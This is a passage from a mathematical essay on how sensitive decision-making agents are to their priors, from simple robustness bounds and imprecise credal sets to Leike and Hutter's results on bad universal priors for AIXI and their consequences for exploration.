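Suppose all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so that every $v_i(\pi)$ does too. For any policy,

$$V_w(\pi)-V_{w'}(\pi)=\sum_i(w_i-w'_i)\,v_i(\pi).$$

The positive differences $w_i-w'_i$ add up to $\delta$, and the negative ones add up to $-\delta$. Multiplying each difference by a number between 0 and 1 therefore gives a total between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. So each policy's value changes by at most $\delta$, and so does the best value, which is therefore continuous in $w$.

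Now let $\pi$ be the best policy under the old prior $w$ and $\pi'$ the best under the new prior $w'$. Then

$$V_{w'}(\pi)\;\ge\;V_w(\pi)-\delta\;\ge\;V_w(\pi')-\delta\;\ge\;V_{w'}(\pi')-2\delta.$$

The first and last steps use the bound on how much values change, and the middle step uses the fact that $\pi$ was best under $w$. An agent that keeps its old policy therefore loses at most $2\delta$ in value under the new prior.

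The factor of 2 is necessary. Suppose one action is worth 1 under $H_1$ and 0 under $H_2$, and another is worth 0 under $H_1$ and 1 under $H_2$. With equal weights on the hypotheses, both actions are worth 0.5. If $\delta$ of the weight moves from $H_1$ to $H_2$, the first action is worth $0.5-\delta$ and the second $0.5+\delta$, a difference of $2\delta$.

Most problems are milder than this. When the weight on $H_1$ in the urn example goes from 0.59 to 0.61, $\delta$ is 0.02 and the bound is 0.04, but an agent that keeps betting on red loses only 0.003. The safe act does better than the bet by 0.12 under $H_1$ and worse by 0.18 under $H_2$, so moving $\delta$ of the weight from $H_2$ to $H_1$ shifts the comparison by $(0.12 + 0.18)\delta = 0.3\delta$, which is 0.006 here. Half of that shift cancels the bet's initial advantage, and the other half is the agent's loss.

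The same figure can be used to measure how robust a decision is. With equal weights the bet leads by 0.03, and $0.03/0.3=0.1$, so the weight on $H_1$ has to rise by 0.1 before the best action changes. *Robust Bayesian Choice* (Stanca, 2023) describes this way of measuring robustness as the main approach of Fishburn and colleagues in 1968.

Errors about payoffs can have the same effect as errors about weights, because the value depends only on the products of the two. If the safe act's advantage under $H_1$ were 0.24 instead of 0.12, the switching point would be the same as if the agent had doubled its odds on $H_1$. *Asymptotic global robustness in bayesian decision theory* (2004) cites a stronger result by Rubin, that under a weak set of axioms for rational behaviour, the prior and the loss function can't be separated.

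If the payoffs span $B$ instead of 1, the bound becomes $2\delta B$, so it guarantees little when a loss of 1,000 is possible, even if $\delta$ is small. It also guarantees little when $\delta$ is large, which can happen when someone changes the universal machine that defines a universal prior.

### Agents that don't maximize

So far the agent has always taken the policy with the highest value. Other ways of using a prior can be more sensitive to it. One is Thompson sampling, which acts on a randomly drawn hypothesis. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021) study it for precise hypotheses in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*. They prove that, over $H$ steps with average rewards between 0 and 1, sampling with the wrong prior instead of the right one changes the expected total reward by at most $2H^2\delta$.

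An agent that maximizes expected total reward has payoffs between 0 and $H$, so it loses at most $2H\delta$. Over 100 steps with $\delta=0.001$, that is 0.2, whereas the bound for Thompson sampling is 20. The bound for Thompson sampling has an extra factor of $H$ because a slightly wrong posterior can change the action at any of the $H$ steps, and a single changed action can affect everything the agent learns afterwards. Simchowitz and colleagues show that some priors produce losses of this order, though most priors presumably lead to smaller losses.

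They also describe a rule with no such bound, which always pulls a particular arm of a slot machine if the prior gives any probability to that arm being best. Raising that probability from zero to one in a billion completely changes the agent's behaviour. The unweighted union has a similar weakness, since adding a single hypothesis made the bet on red worthless. An agent that drops its weights because it can't justify them still has to decide which hypotheses to include, and that decision can matter more than the weights.

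### Unlikely hypotheses

The $2\delta$ bound applies to the loss weighted by the new prior. If both priors give a hypothesis little weight, outcomes under it barely affect that loss, so an agent can satisfy the bound and still do very badly if the hypothesis is true.

Suppose a risky action is worth 0.51 under an ordinary hypothesis and 0 under a rare one, while a safe action is worth 0.5 under both. The risky action is better if the rare hypothesis has a weight below 1/51, or just under 0.02. An agent that gives it a weight of 0.01 therefore chooses the risky action. Under a prior that gives it 0.03, the expected value of that choice is about 0.005 lower than that of the safe action, but if the rare hypothesis is true, the agent loses 0.5.

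More generally, if a policy's regret under each hypothesis is measured against the best policy for that hypothesis, and this regret averages $\varepsilon$ over the prior, then the regret under a hypothesis of weight $w_i$ can be as high as $\varepsilon/w_i$. The risky action has an average regret of 0.005 under the first agent's prior, so its regret under a hypothesis of weight 0.01 can be as high as 0.005/0.01 = 0.5.

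A prior that gives a hypothesis too little weight can also stop the agent from finding out that the hypothesis is true. In an example from *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024), safe arms give one unit of reward half the time, and a risky arm may do so three quarters of the time. The agent uses Thompson sampling for $T$ periods, with a prior that gives each risky arm a probability of only $1/T^2$ of being good. With a few arms, the chance that the agent ever tries a risky one is of order $1/T$. If one of them is good, the agent loses nearly a quarter of a unit of reward per period on average, and increasing $T$ doesn't reduce this loss.

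This prior is far from the truth if good risky arms are common, so the result doesn't contradict the bounds. But it shows why a planner has to judge $\delta$ against the length of the problem. The total reward at stake over $T$ periods is of order $T$, so an error in the weights is negligible only if it is small compared with $1/T$.

### Imprecision can remove a threshold

In the urn example, the imprecise agent has a switching point, as a Bayesian would. But if we remove the safe act, so that the agent chooses between a bet that pays 1 on red and a bet that pays 1 on black, there is no switching point.

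A Bayesian might replace the two ranges by their midpoints, 0.4 and 0.7. The chance of red is then $0.7-0.3\lambda$, which falls below one half as the weight $\lambda$ rises past 2/3, so the best bet changes from red to black there.

For the maximin agent, the bet on red is worth $0.5-0.3\lambda$ and the bet on black is worth $0.1+0.3\lambda$. These values are also equal at $\lambda=2/3$. But this agent can do better than either bet by tossing a fair coin to decide which one to take.

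| Weight on $H_1$ | Bet on red | Bet on black | Fair coin between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 1/3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 2/3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The fair coin toss wins half the time whatever the chance of red. No strategy can guarantee more, because the mixed range for that chance, from $0.5-0.3\lambda$ to $0.9-0.3\lambda$, always includes one half, where every strategy wins half the time. If $\lambda$ is above zero, the range also includes values on both sides of one half. A strategy that favours red wins less than half the time when the chance of red is below one half, and one that favours black wins less than half the time when it is above. The coin toss is therefore the unique best choice at every positive weight on $H_1$, so the agent doesn't need to get that weight right, as a Bayesian would.

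This works only if nothing in the environment can predict the result of the coin toss. Suppose whoever fills the urn sees the result first. Then the worst case after "red" is an urn with few red balls, and the worst case after "black" is an urn with many. Tossing the coin is worth the average of the two separate bets, which is 0.3 at every $\lambda$. One of the two bets is always worth at least that much, so the agent has no reason to toss the coin, and the threshold at 2/3 returns.

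The answer also depends on the ranges. If the chance of red under $H_2$ were between 0.6 and 0.9, the lower end of the mixed range would be $0.6-0.4\lambda$, which is above one half when $\lambda$ is below 0.25. The agent would bet on red below that weight and toss the coin above it. A Bayesian using midpoints would switch from red to black at about 0.71, so in this case imprecision moves the threshold instead of removing it. In the problem with the safe act, randomizing doesn't help. The safe act pays the same whatever the urn contains, so mixing it with the bet on red gives a value between those of the two acts.

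The stability also has a drawback. If the midpoints are right and $\lambda$ is 0.2, betting on red wins 64% of the time and the coin toss wins 50%. The agent is insensitive to the weights partly because it doesn't use all the information they provide.

### Changing the credal sets

An agent with imprecise hypotheses has to choose the limits of its credal sets as well as the weights, and those limits may be just as hard to justify. Two credal sets $K$ and $K'$ are within $\eta$ of each other if every distribution in either set is at a total variation distance of at most $\eta$ from some distribution in the other. The smallest such $\eta$ is the Hausdorff distance between the sets, which we can use to measure a change in a credal set. With two colours of ball, each set is an interval of probabilities for one colour, and the distance is the gap between the lower ends or the gap between the upper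 ends, whichever is larger.

Take any payoff between 0 and 1, and let $p'$ be its worst distribution in $K'$. Some $p$ in $K$ is within $\eta$ of $p'$, so the payoff's expected value under $p$ is at most $\eta$ higher. The lower expectation over $K$ is therefore at most $\eta$ above the lower expectation over $K'$, and swapping $K$ and $K'$ gives the reverse bound. If the weights also move by $\delta$, no policy's value changes by more than $\delta+\eta$, and an agent that keeps its old policy loses at most $2(\delta+\eta)$. If the credal sets vary with the policy, $\eta$ must bound the change for every policy.

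If the lower limit under $H_1$ falls from 0.2 to 0.19, the weight at which the agent stops betting on red falls from 0.6 to about 0.58. Raising the upper limit from 0.6 to 0.7 moves the set ten times as far in Hausdorff distance but doesn't affect this decision, because the bet on red depends only on the lower limit. So the Hausdorff distance often overstates how much a change in a credal set matters.

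*Finite Approximations To Coherent Choice* (Troffaes, 2007) proves similar bounds for E-admissibility and maximality, the rules that return a list of acceptable options. It measures a change in a distribution by the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which is twice the total variation distance. If the credal set changes by at most $\delta$ on this measure, and the payoffs by at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of their range, an acceptable option becomes suboptimal by at most about $2(\varepsilon+\delta)$ of that range. A small change can still remove an option from the exact list, but the option stays on a list that allows this much suboptimality.

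Troffaes asked whether a computer could replace an awkward credal set with a finite list of distributions. In general the list can be enormous. For eight outcomes and $\delta=0.05$, his upper bound is about 600 billion distributions. For maximality, however, only the corners of the set need approximating. The same is true for maximin, because a payoff's expected value is always lowest at some corner.

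### Are imprecise methods more robust?

Cattaneo (2013), in *On the Robustness of Imprecise Probability Methods*, argues that, in general, imprecise probabilities don't make conclusions more robust, although people often recommend them for that reason. In his main example, an experiment has succeeded in six of seven trials, and someone must bet on or against success in the eighth. A bet on success gains 1 if the trial succeeds and loses 4 if it fails, and the opposite bet has the opposite payoffs. Betting on success is therefore better if the probability of success is above 0.8.

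A common family of priors has two parameters, a strength $s$ and a mean $t$. The agent reasons as though it had already seen $s$ trials with a fraction $t$ of successes, so its probability of success in the eighth trial is

$$\frac{st+6}{s+7}.$$

With $t=1/2$, two standard priors for someone who knows almost nothing lead to opposite bets. Thomas Bayes's choice of $s=2$ gives a probability of success of 0.778, so the best action is to bet against success. Harold Jeffreys's choice of $s=1$ gives 0.8125, so the best action is to bet on it.

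The most popular imprecise version allows every $t$ between 0 and 1, but the agent must still choose $s$, and the usual choices are again 1 and 2.

| $s$ | Range for the probability of success | Value of betting on success | Value of betting against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 to 0.875 | −0.25 | −0.375 |
| 2 | 0.667 to 0.889 | −0.667 | −0.444 |

The maximin rule also recommends betting on success when $s$ is 1 and against it when $s$ is 2. The imprecise agent avoids choosing $t$, but symmetry had already made that choice fairly easy. The agent must still choose $s$, which is the choice that caused the disagreement.

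Tossing a fair coin to choose between the two bets is worth exactly zero here, which is more than either bet is worth at both values of $s$, so randomizing would settle this case. But Cattaneo points out that the best way to randomize still changes abruptly at some value of $s$. For maximin this happens at $s=1/2$, because below that value the probability of success is certain to be above 0.8 and the agent should bet on success. At odds of 5 to 2, which he also considers, the change happens at $s=1.4$, so the two usual choices of $s$ again lead to different actions, the bet for one and the coin for the other.

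Cattaneo attributes the belief that imprecise methods are robust to a confusion about what varies. A credal set contains many precise priors, and a conclusion that holds for all of them doesn't depend on which is right. But the set is also an assumption, so the robustness of an imprecise method depends on what happens to its conclusions when the set changes. He grants that an imprecise analysis can be more credible because it assumes less. He seems right to separate credibility from robustness. Imprecision can remove a particular threshold, as it did with the red and black bets, but it gives no general protection against thresholds.

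### What statisticians call a stable decision

Robust Bayesian analysis, the branch of statistics that studies this problem, has global and local methods, as *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (2014) explains. Global methods vary the prior over a class and examine the resulting range of conclusions, while local methods examine the effects of small changes to one prior.

Kadane and Chuang (1978), in *Stable Decision Problems*, ask whether small errors in the prior and the losses can lead to substantially worse decisions. They call a problem strongly stable if the extra loss from acting on approximations goes to zero as the approximations approach the truth. They use weak convergence, which is more permissive than convergence in total variation. Under weak convergence, moving probability to a neighbouring outcome is a small change, whereas total variation counts all the probability moved,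 however short the distance.

The difference shows up in a problem with only two options, adapted from an earlier version of the paper, Kadane and Chuang's *Stable Decision Problems* (1976). A clerk must label a parcel "up to 10 kg" or "over 10 kg", and a wrong label carries a loss of 1. The clerk thinks the parcel weighs less than 10 kg with probability 0.3, exactly 10 kg with probability 0.4, and more than 10 kg with probability 0.3. The label "up to 10 kg" is wrong 30% of the time under this prior. If the 0.4 probability belongs at 10.001 kg instead, that label is wrong 70% of the time, so a one-gram error in the prior raises the clerk's expected loss by 0.4. The total variation distance between the two priors is also 0.4, so the $2\delta$ bound holds, but few people would call a one-gram shift a large change.

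Kadane and Chuang prove that a problem is strongly stable under any prior if the losses are bounded and vary continuously with the unknown quantity, uniformly across decisions. The parcel problem fails to be strongly stable because its losses jump at 10 kg.

Unbounded losses cause a different failure, even when the prior changes little in total variation. Suppose an agent must guess a number and loses the square of its error. Its best guess is the mean of its prior, say 0. In an example that Stanca credits to Kadane and Chuang, the agent moves $1/n$ of its prior probability to the number $n^2$, and the best guess becomes $n$. With $n=1{,}000$, moving a thousandth of the probability changes the best guess from 0 to 1,000, and keeping the old guess adds a million to the expected loss. If the unknown number and the guess must both lie in a bounded interval, the problem is stable again.

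Kadane and Srinivasan (1996), in *Bayesian Robustness and Stability*, report a general criterion due to Salinetti. It requires a continuity condition on the losses, which the parcel problem violates. When the condition holds, a decision problem is strongly stable if and only if nearly optimal decisions stay bounded as the prior converges. In the guessing problem, these decisions diverge to infinity.

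These results mostly concern the loss from a decision, but sometimes the decision itself is stable too. Stanca considers options with bounded, continuous payoffs, where finitely many options can approximate all the rest as closely as desired. The best value is then continuous in the prior, and if there is only one best option, it is stable. The urn agent can therefore jump only because of a tie. Kadane and Srinivasan show that when the options form a continuum and the loss is smooth and strictly convex, the best decision in a strongly stable problem changes smoothly with the prior. For instance, the best guess of a number between 0 and 1 under squared error is the mean, which moves by at most $\delta$.

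### Small changes after surprising evidence

All the bounds compare policies before any evidence arrives. Evidence can magnify a small difference between priors, because Bayes' rule divides by the probability of the evidence. Suppose an agent's hypotheses give some observation a probability of 1 in 10,000. A second agent has the same prior, except that it reserves a weight of 0.001 for a hypothesis that makes the observation certain, so the two priors differ by 0.001. After the observation, the second agent gives the extra hypothesis a probability of 91%, while the first agent still gives it zero.

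*Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013) shows that this can happen however small the change is, even in total variation. The $2\delta$ bound still holds because the surprising observation is unlikely. The second agent's prior gives it a probability of about 0.0011, so losing everything after it would add at most about 0.0011 to the first agent's expected loss. But the bound doesn't limit the agent's expected loss once it has made the observation.

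For imprecise hypotheses, a small change in the prior can make the posterior jump. In another of Cattaneo's examples, a quantity is 1, 2 or 3, and the agent knows only that its expected value is at least $x$. The agent then learns that the quantity isn't 2 and updates each distribution separately, discarding any that gave this evidence probability zero.

If $x$ is 1.99, the credal set includes a distribution with probability 0.01 on 1 and 0.99 on 2. After the evidence, that distribution makes the quantity certain to be 1, so the lower expectation is 1. If $x$ is 2.01, every distribution in the set puts more probability on 3 than on 1, and the lower expectation after the evidence is 2.01. In a Bayesian analysis, the expected value would change very quickly with the prior, but it wouldn't jump.

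The two credal sets are 0.01 apart in Hausdorff distance, so with payoffs between 0 and 1, the value of any plan made before the evidence differs by at most 0.01 between them. The infra-Bayesian update preserves this bound when the off-event utility is right, because the agent then keeps to its plan. The bound can fail if the agent instead updates every distribution and chooses again.

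## How strongly does AIXI depend on its prior?

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal agent, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. Its prior covers every environment that a computer program can describe and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Program length depends on the programming language, and changing the language can change the prior so much that the $2\delta$ bound guarantees nothing. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that a badly chosen language can make AIXI keep to almost any computable policy, even a mediocre one.

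### How AIXI chooses

At each step the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Each of AIXI's hypotheses is a single environment, so there are no credal sets here. The class contains every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. (Some of these are semimeasures, whose predictions may sum to less than one.)

The weights come from a universal machine $U$, a computer that can run any other computer's programs once it has a suitable translator. Let $K_U(\nu)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment $\nu$ on $U$. The mixture is

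$$\xi_U=\sum_\nu 2^{-K_U(\nu)}\,\nu.$$

Ray Solomonoff introduced a prior over sequences in the 1960s, and AIXI extends it to acting. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) gives the same formula for Solomonoff's prior. An environment with a $K$-bit program gets weight $2^{-K}$, which is the chance that $K$ tosses of a fair coin spell out that program. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit program gets about a million times the weight of one with a 30-bit program.

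Write $V_\nu^\pi$ for the expected discounted reward of policy $\pi$ in $\nu$, scaled so that a reward of $r$ at every step has a value of $r$. AIXI follows a policy that maximizes this value in the mixture:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_\pi V_{\xi_U}^\pi=\arg\max_\pi\sum_\nu 2^{-K_U(\nu)}\,V_\nu^\pi.$$

No program can compute this policy exactly. AIXI is optimal only in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward under the same prior. Other agents can earn more than AIXI in some environments, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out.

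### A bounded factor can be a large change

Suppose $V$ is another universal machine, and $U$ needs a translator of $c$ bits to run $V$'s programs. Any program for $V$ then becomes a program for $U$ that is $c$ bits longer, so

$$K_U(\nu)\le K_V(\nu)+c,\qquad 2^{-K_U(\nu)}\ge 2^{-c}\,2^{-K_V(\nu)}.$$

A translator in the other direction gives the reverse bound with its own constant. Changing the machine therefore multiplies each weight by a factor between two fixed positive limits, however complex the environment is. This result is called the invariance theorem. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), algorithmic information theorists usually treat the choice of machine as largely insignificant for this reason, and prove only theorems that hold for every universal machine.

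But a 10-bit translator allows weights to differ by a factor of 1,024, and a prior can change almost completely within that limit. Leike and Hutter prove that if $\xi$ is a universal mixture and $\rho$ is any environment in AIXI's class, then $0.001\,\xi+0.999\,\rho$ is also a universal mixture. Every environment keeps at least a thousandth of its old weight, which corresponds to about 10 bits, but 99.9% of the weight is now on one hand-picked environment. If $\rho$ had little weight before, the total variation distance between the two priors is almost 0.999. The $2\delta$ bound is then nearly 2, which is no constraint because the loss can never exceed 1.

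### Why a predictor recovers

For prediction, a bounded factor is harmless in the long run. Suppose a sequence of bits follows a deterministic rule to which the mixture gives a weight of 0.001. The mixture then gives the sequence a probability of at least 0.001, however long it gets. Whenever the predictor predicts the wrong bit, it has given the right one a probability of at most one half, so its probability for the sequence falls by at least half. Ten mistakes would take that probability below 0.001, so the predictor makes at most nine. A machine that lengthens the rule's program by ten bits raises the limit by ten mistakes.

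For random sequences, the same argument bounds the total excess log loss, a standard measure of prediction error, by the length of the true hypothesis's program. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, stresses that this bound is always finite but can be made arbitrarily large by a poor enough choice of machine. The choice of machine therefore still matters to someone who needs good predictions within the next hundred steps.

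A predictor sees the next bit whatever it predicted, so it always gets the evidence that corrects its mistakes. An agent, however, sees only the results of the actions it takes. Hutter proved that AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value while it follows that policy, but there is no such guarantee for the actions it leaves untried.

### Two environments and two buttons

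A small example shows how a prior can keep an agent from collecting evidence against that prior. At every step, the agent presses a left or a right button. In the ordinary environment, left gives a reward of 0.5 and right gives 1. In the trap environment, left also gives 0.5, but the first press of the right button makes the reward 0 at that step and every later one.

If the trap has weight $\lambda$, pressing left forever is worth 0.5 and pressing right is worth $1-\lambda$. Pressing left for a while before trying right has a value between these, because pressing left gives no information about the right button.

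| Weight on the trap | Always left | Press right | Choice | Reward per step if the ordinary environment is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.99 | Right | 1 |
| 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.60 | Right | 1 |
| 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.40 | Left | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.01 | Left | 0.5 |

In the last row, the agent settles for half the available reward. After a million steps its weight on the trap is still 0.99, because both environments gave the same probability to every reward it saw. All its predictions have been perfect. Pressing the right button once would reveal which environment it is in, but the agent believes there is a 99% chance that doing so would lose it all future reward.

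Moving from the first row to the last multiplies the odds on the trap by $99^2=9{,}801$. This corresponds to a relative change in program length of about 13 bits, which is less than two characters of ordinary computer text.

The agent in the last row acts correctly given its prior, and its caution would be right if the trap were real. But its experience will look the same whether or not the trap is real.

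### How the dogmatic prior works

In the example, the prior was over two environments. AIXI considers infinitely many, and one might hope that the others would somehow tempt it to try the right button. Leike and Hutter show that they needn't. They start with any universal mixture $\xi$, any computable policy $\pi$ and any threshold $\varepsilon>0$, and build a new prior in three steps:

1. Define an environment $\nu$ that produces the same observations and rewards as $\xi$ for as long as the agent acts as $\pi$ would. After the first different action, every reward is 0. Leike and Hutter call this going to hell.
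2. Check that $\nu$ belongs to AIXI's class. It does, because a program can approximate $\xi$ from below and can compute what $\pi$ would do.
3. Mix the two as $\xi'=\tfrac12\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\xi$. By the lemma on mixtures, $\xi'$ is again a universal mixture, so every environment in the class has positive weight.

While the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ and $\xi$ give the same probability to everything it sees. Their weights therefore stay in the ratio of 1 to $\varepsilon$, which makes them $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ once they sum to one. Now compare the agent's options after some history $h$. Continuing with $\pi$ is worth $V_\xi^\pi(h)$, because $\nu$ and $\xi$ agree about that policy. Any other action is worth 0 under $\nu$ and at most 1 under $\xi$, so its value in the new mixture is at most

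$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\times 0+\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\times 1=\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}<\varepsilon.$$

So whenever $V_\xi^\pi(h)>\varepsilon$, $\pi$'s action is the only optimal one. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, AIXI follows $\pi$ as long as it expects more than 1% of the maximum reward from doing so, no matter how much better another policy would do. It deviates only when it expects less than that, since it then has little to lose.

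Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), gives a version of the argument that doesn't need the mixture to be in the class. It pairs each environment with a copy that punishes deviation from $\pi$, and moves most of the original's weight to the copy. Leike and Hutter note that the argument applies to Bayesian agents in general if nothing restricts how their priors spread weight over environments that react to the agent's actions.

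A dogmatic prior can make AIXI perform poorly, even though it is meant to be an ideal agent. Suppose AIXI earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and the policy $\pi$ gets every third bit right. A prior that is dogmatic about $\pi$ holds AIXI to an average reward of 1/3, while guessing at random would earn 1/2. On a slot machine with several arms, such a prior can keep AIXI on any arm with a nonzero expected reward, even if another arm is better.

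An agent that cares only about its next reward is an exception. It succeeds at sequence prediction because a threat about the future can't deter it. Bayesian agents also do well in the long run in ergodic Markov decision processes, provided they look further and further ahead as time passes. In these environments every state remains reachable and no mistake is permanent, so a threat of permanent ruin isn't credible.

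### Other bad priors

Leike and Hutter also construct an indifference prior for an agent with a fixed lifetime of $m$ steps. With two actions, their machine reads the first $m$ bits of every program as a mask and replaces the agent's action with the other one at each step where the mask has a 1. All masks have the same weight. With one step and two buttons, half the weight goes to environments in which the buttons are swapped. Every sequence of actions leads to the same distribution of rewards when averaged over the masks, so all policies are optimal and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

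This prior is more fragile than the dogmatic one. The machine has no programs of $m$ bits or fewer, and the result no longer holds if the agent's lifetime grows while the machine stays the same.

The thesis adds a prior aimed at AIXItl, Hutter's computable approximation to AIXI. AIXItl looks for short proofs that a program never overstates the value of its own policy, then acts on the verified program with the highest claimed value. Leike's machine, which defines the prior, gives the same results as an ordinary one, so predictions don't change. But as it runs, it also searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, and would output an impossibly high value if it found one. Assuming the axioms are consistent, it never will, but Gödel showed that such axioms can't prove their own consistency. An AIXItl that relies on them therefore can't verify any program,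 so it has none to act on.

### What is left of AIXI's optimality

Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring a policy's intelligence by its average value over all computable environments, with weights from a universal prior:

$$\Upsilon_\xi(\pi)=\sum_\nu w_\nu V_\nu^\pi=V_\xi^\pi.$$

AIXI has the highest possible score by definition if the measure and the agent use the same machine. Leike and Hutter show that if the machines differ, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest score of any policy. With the measure fixed, the dogmatic prior lowers the score this far because it can make AIXI follow a terrible policy.

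Fixing the agent and choosing the measure is even simpler. For AIXI, we can choose a measure that puts weight 0.999 on an environment where the reward is always 0 if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would take, and always 1 otherwise. The remaining 0.001 is spread as before. AIXI and every policy with the same first action then score at most 0.001, while all other policies score at least 0.999. There is also a universal prior under which doing nothing is almost the most intelligent policy.

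A policy is Pareto optimal if no rival does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This standard uses no weights, but every policy, including AIXI, meets it, so it gives no reason to prefer AIXI. A rival that does better somewhere must at some point act differently after the same history. Some computable environment reproduces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes the original policy's action and 0 forever if it doesn't. Any such rival does worse there than the original policy, so the original is Pareto optimal.

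Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, which seems right. The theorems don't show that AIXI would behave badly on any machine people use. In an ordinary programming language, a program that punishes every departure from $\pi$ is about as long as one that rewards every departure, so neither obviously dominates the prior. But this is a plausibility argument about languages that look ordinary to us, and nobody has proved it.

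### The search for a natural machine

One proposed way to rule out strange machines is to admit only those with short translators to and from some reference machine. In Leike and Hutter's constructions, the dogmatic machine can run the reference machine's programs with $-\log_2\varepsilon$ extra bits, rounded up, which is seven bits for $\varepsilon=0.01$. In the other direction, the translator needs roughly as many bits as it takes to describe the reference machine, $\pi$ and $\varepsilon$. A policy like "do nothing" has a very short description, so the limit on translator length would have to be strict to exclude a simple dogma. The proposal also leaves the original problem of choosing a machine, because somebody has to choose the reference machine.

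Markus Müller tried to avoid that choice in 2010. He imagined moving at random from one universal machine to another, with a move more likely when the translator between the two machines is shorter. He looked for a stationary distribution, one that such moves leave unchanged. It would have given each machine a weight without favouring any in advance, but he found that no such distribution exists.

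Averaging over all universal machines doesn't remove the dependence on the prior either. Young proves that, for sequence prediction, any weighted average of the priors of all universal machines is the prior of some universal machine, and that every universal prior is such an average. With unrestricted weights, the average can therefore be any universal prior. Young concludes that a natural class of machines, if there is one, has to restrict the weights. The proof covers sequences rather than environments, but Leike and Hutter's lemma about mixing suggests that averaging wouldn't help for agents either.

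### Exploring more, and what it costs

Leike and Hutter attribute the problem to a lack of exploration. An agent that discounts the future has to start collecting reward early, when it knows little and depends heavily on its prior, and it may then never learn enough to correct that prior. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp adds bursts of exploration. It is weakly asymptotically optimal in every environment in AIXI's class and for every universal machine, meaning that the gap between its value and the best value still attainable goes to zero on average over time. Laurent Orseau proved that AIXI is not weakly asymptotically optimal.

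Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, prove a result of this kind for a simpler agent, AIQI. It predicts its future rewards directly instead of modelling the environment, and at each step it acts at random with a small fixed probability. For any $\varepsilon>0$, AIQI's settings can be chosen so that the gap eventually stays below $\varepsilon$, provided that its hypotheses include the true distribution of its own rewards. They cite an earlier theorem that no deterministic policy, including AIXI, can achieve this when $\varepsilon$ is below 1/4.

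With the two buttons, AIQI will eventually press the right-hand one by chance. If the environment is ordinary, it finds the better button and gets close to a reward of 1. If the trap is real, it gets 0 forever but still counts as optimal, because 0 is the best value attainable from inside the trap. Leike and Hutter raise this objection to weak asymptotic optimality, and add that BayesExp has to take actions that, by its own beliefs, will very likely lose a great deal of reward. These guarantees remove the dependence on the machine partly by ignoring what the agent loses while it learns about its environment.

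*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026), by Ebtekar and Cohen, takes the opposite approach. Their version of AIXI is deliberately pessimistic and never starts exploring on its own. Once it has learned to expect high rewards, it avoids new situations in which it can't rule out low ones. It sometimes hands control to a mentor, and Ebtekar and Cohen prove that over time it does nearly as well as its best mentor. In the button example, the agent would learn about the right button only if a mentor pressed it. This is safer than pressing at random if the mentors know about the trap, but the agent depends on its mentors for what it can't learn from its prior.

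*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends AIXI to agents that model themselves as part of their universe. The prior matters even more here, because these agents also predict their own actions. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, so the universal prior gives it more weight. An agent can then treat its own decision to cooperate as evidence that a similar agent will cooperate too. Since the choice of universal machine determines which descriptions are short, it can presumably affect whether such agents cooperate.

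### Approximating a universal prior

No computer can calculate a universal mixture, so a real agent would have to plan with an approximation. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, studies what happens when it does. A predictor learns from data that one policy collects, and its expected log loss exceeds the exact mixture's by at most $\eta$ bits per episode. The agent then follows another policy. Let $\kappa$ be the largest ratio between how often the new policy and the old one reach the same history and action. In an environment $\mu$, the predictor's total squared error over an episode is at most

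$$2\ln 2\,\big(K(\mu)+\kappa\,\eta\,2^{K(\mu)}\big).$$

The first term in the brackets is the familiar cost of a universal prior. The second is the cost of approximating it, and it grows exponentially with program length. If $K(\mu)=20$, $\kappa=10$ and $\eta=0.001$, the terms are 20 and about 10,500. On a machine that makes the program ten bits longer, they are 30 and about 10.7 million. So the reassurance that the invariance theorem offers an exact predictor doesn't carry over to an approximate one. (The error can't exceed twice the number of steps, so the larger figures matter only in long episodes.)

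Suwandi proves that, within a single universal mixture, infinitely many computable environments can produce errors of the order of the second term, so the bound isn't just loose. But the factor $2^{K(\mu)}$ disappears if the agent can't tell $\mu$ from the other environments before it makes the predictions in question.

An approximation can also be perfect on its training data and still be useless for choosing actions. In one of Suwandi's examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, and an alternative gives the same reward with probability 0.9. The training data contain only the safe action, and the predictor wrongly puts the alternative's probability of reward at 0.1. Here $\eta$ is zero, yet the agent stays with the safe action and loses 0.4 in expected reward. The two-button problem has the same structure, except that the error there comes from a dogmatic prior instead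 of a gap in the data.

Overestimating an action's value attracts the agent to it. Suppose the agent has to choose a sequence of 20 binary actions. Every sequence gives an average reward of 0.5 except twenty zeros, which gives 0.25, but the predictor values that sequence at 0.75. Random training data contain it about once in a million episodes, so $\eta$ is less than a millionth of a bit, yet the planner picks it. In a longer life, the agent would find out that it was wrong, whereas an agent that is too pessimistic about an action never tries it.

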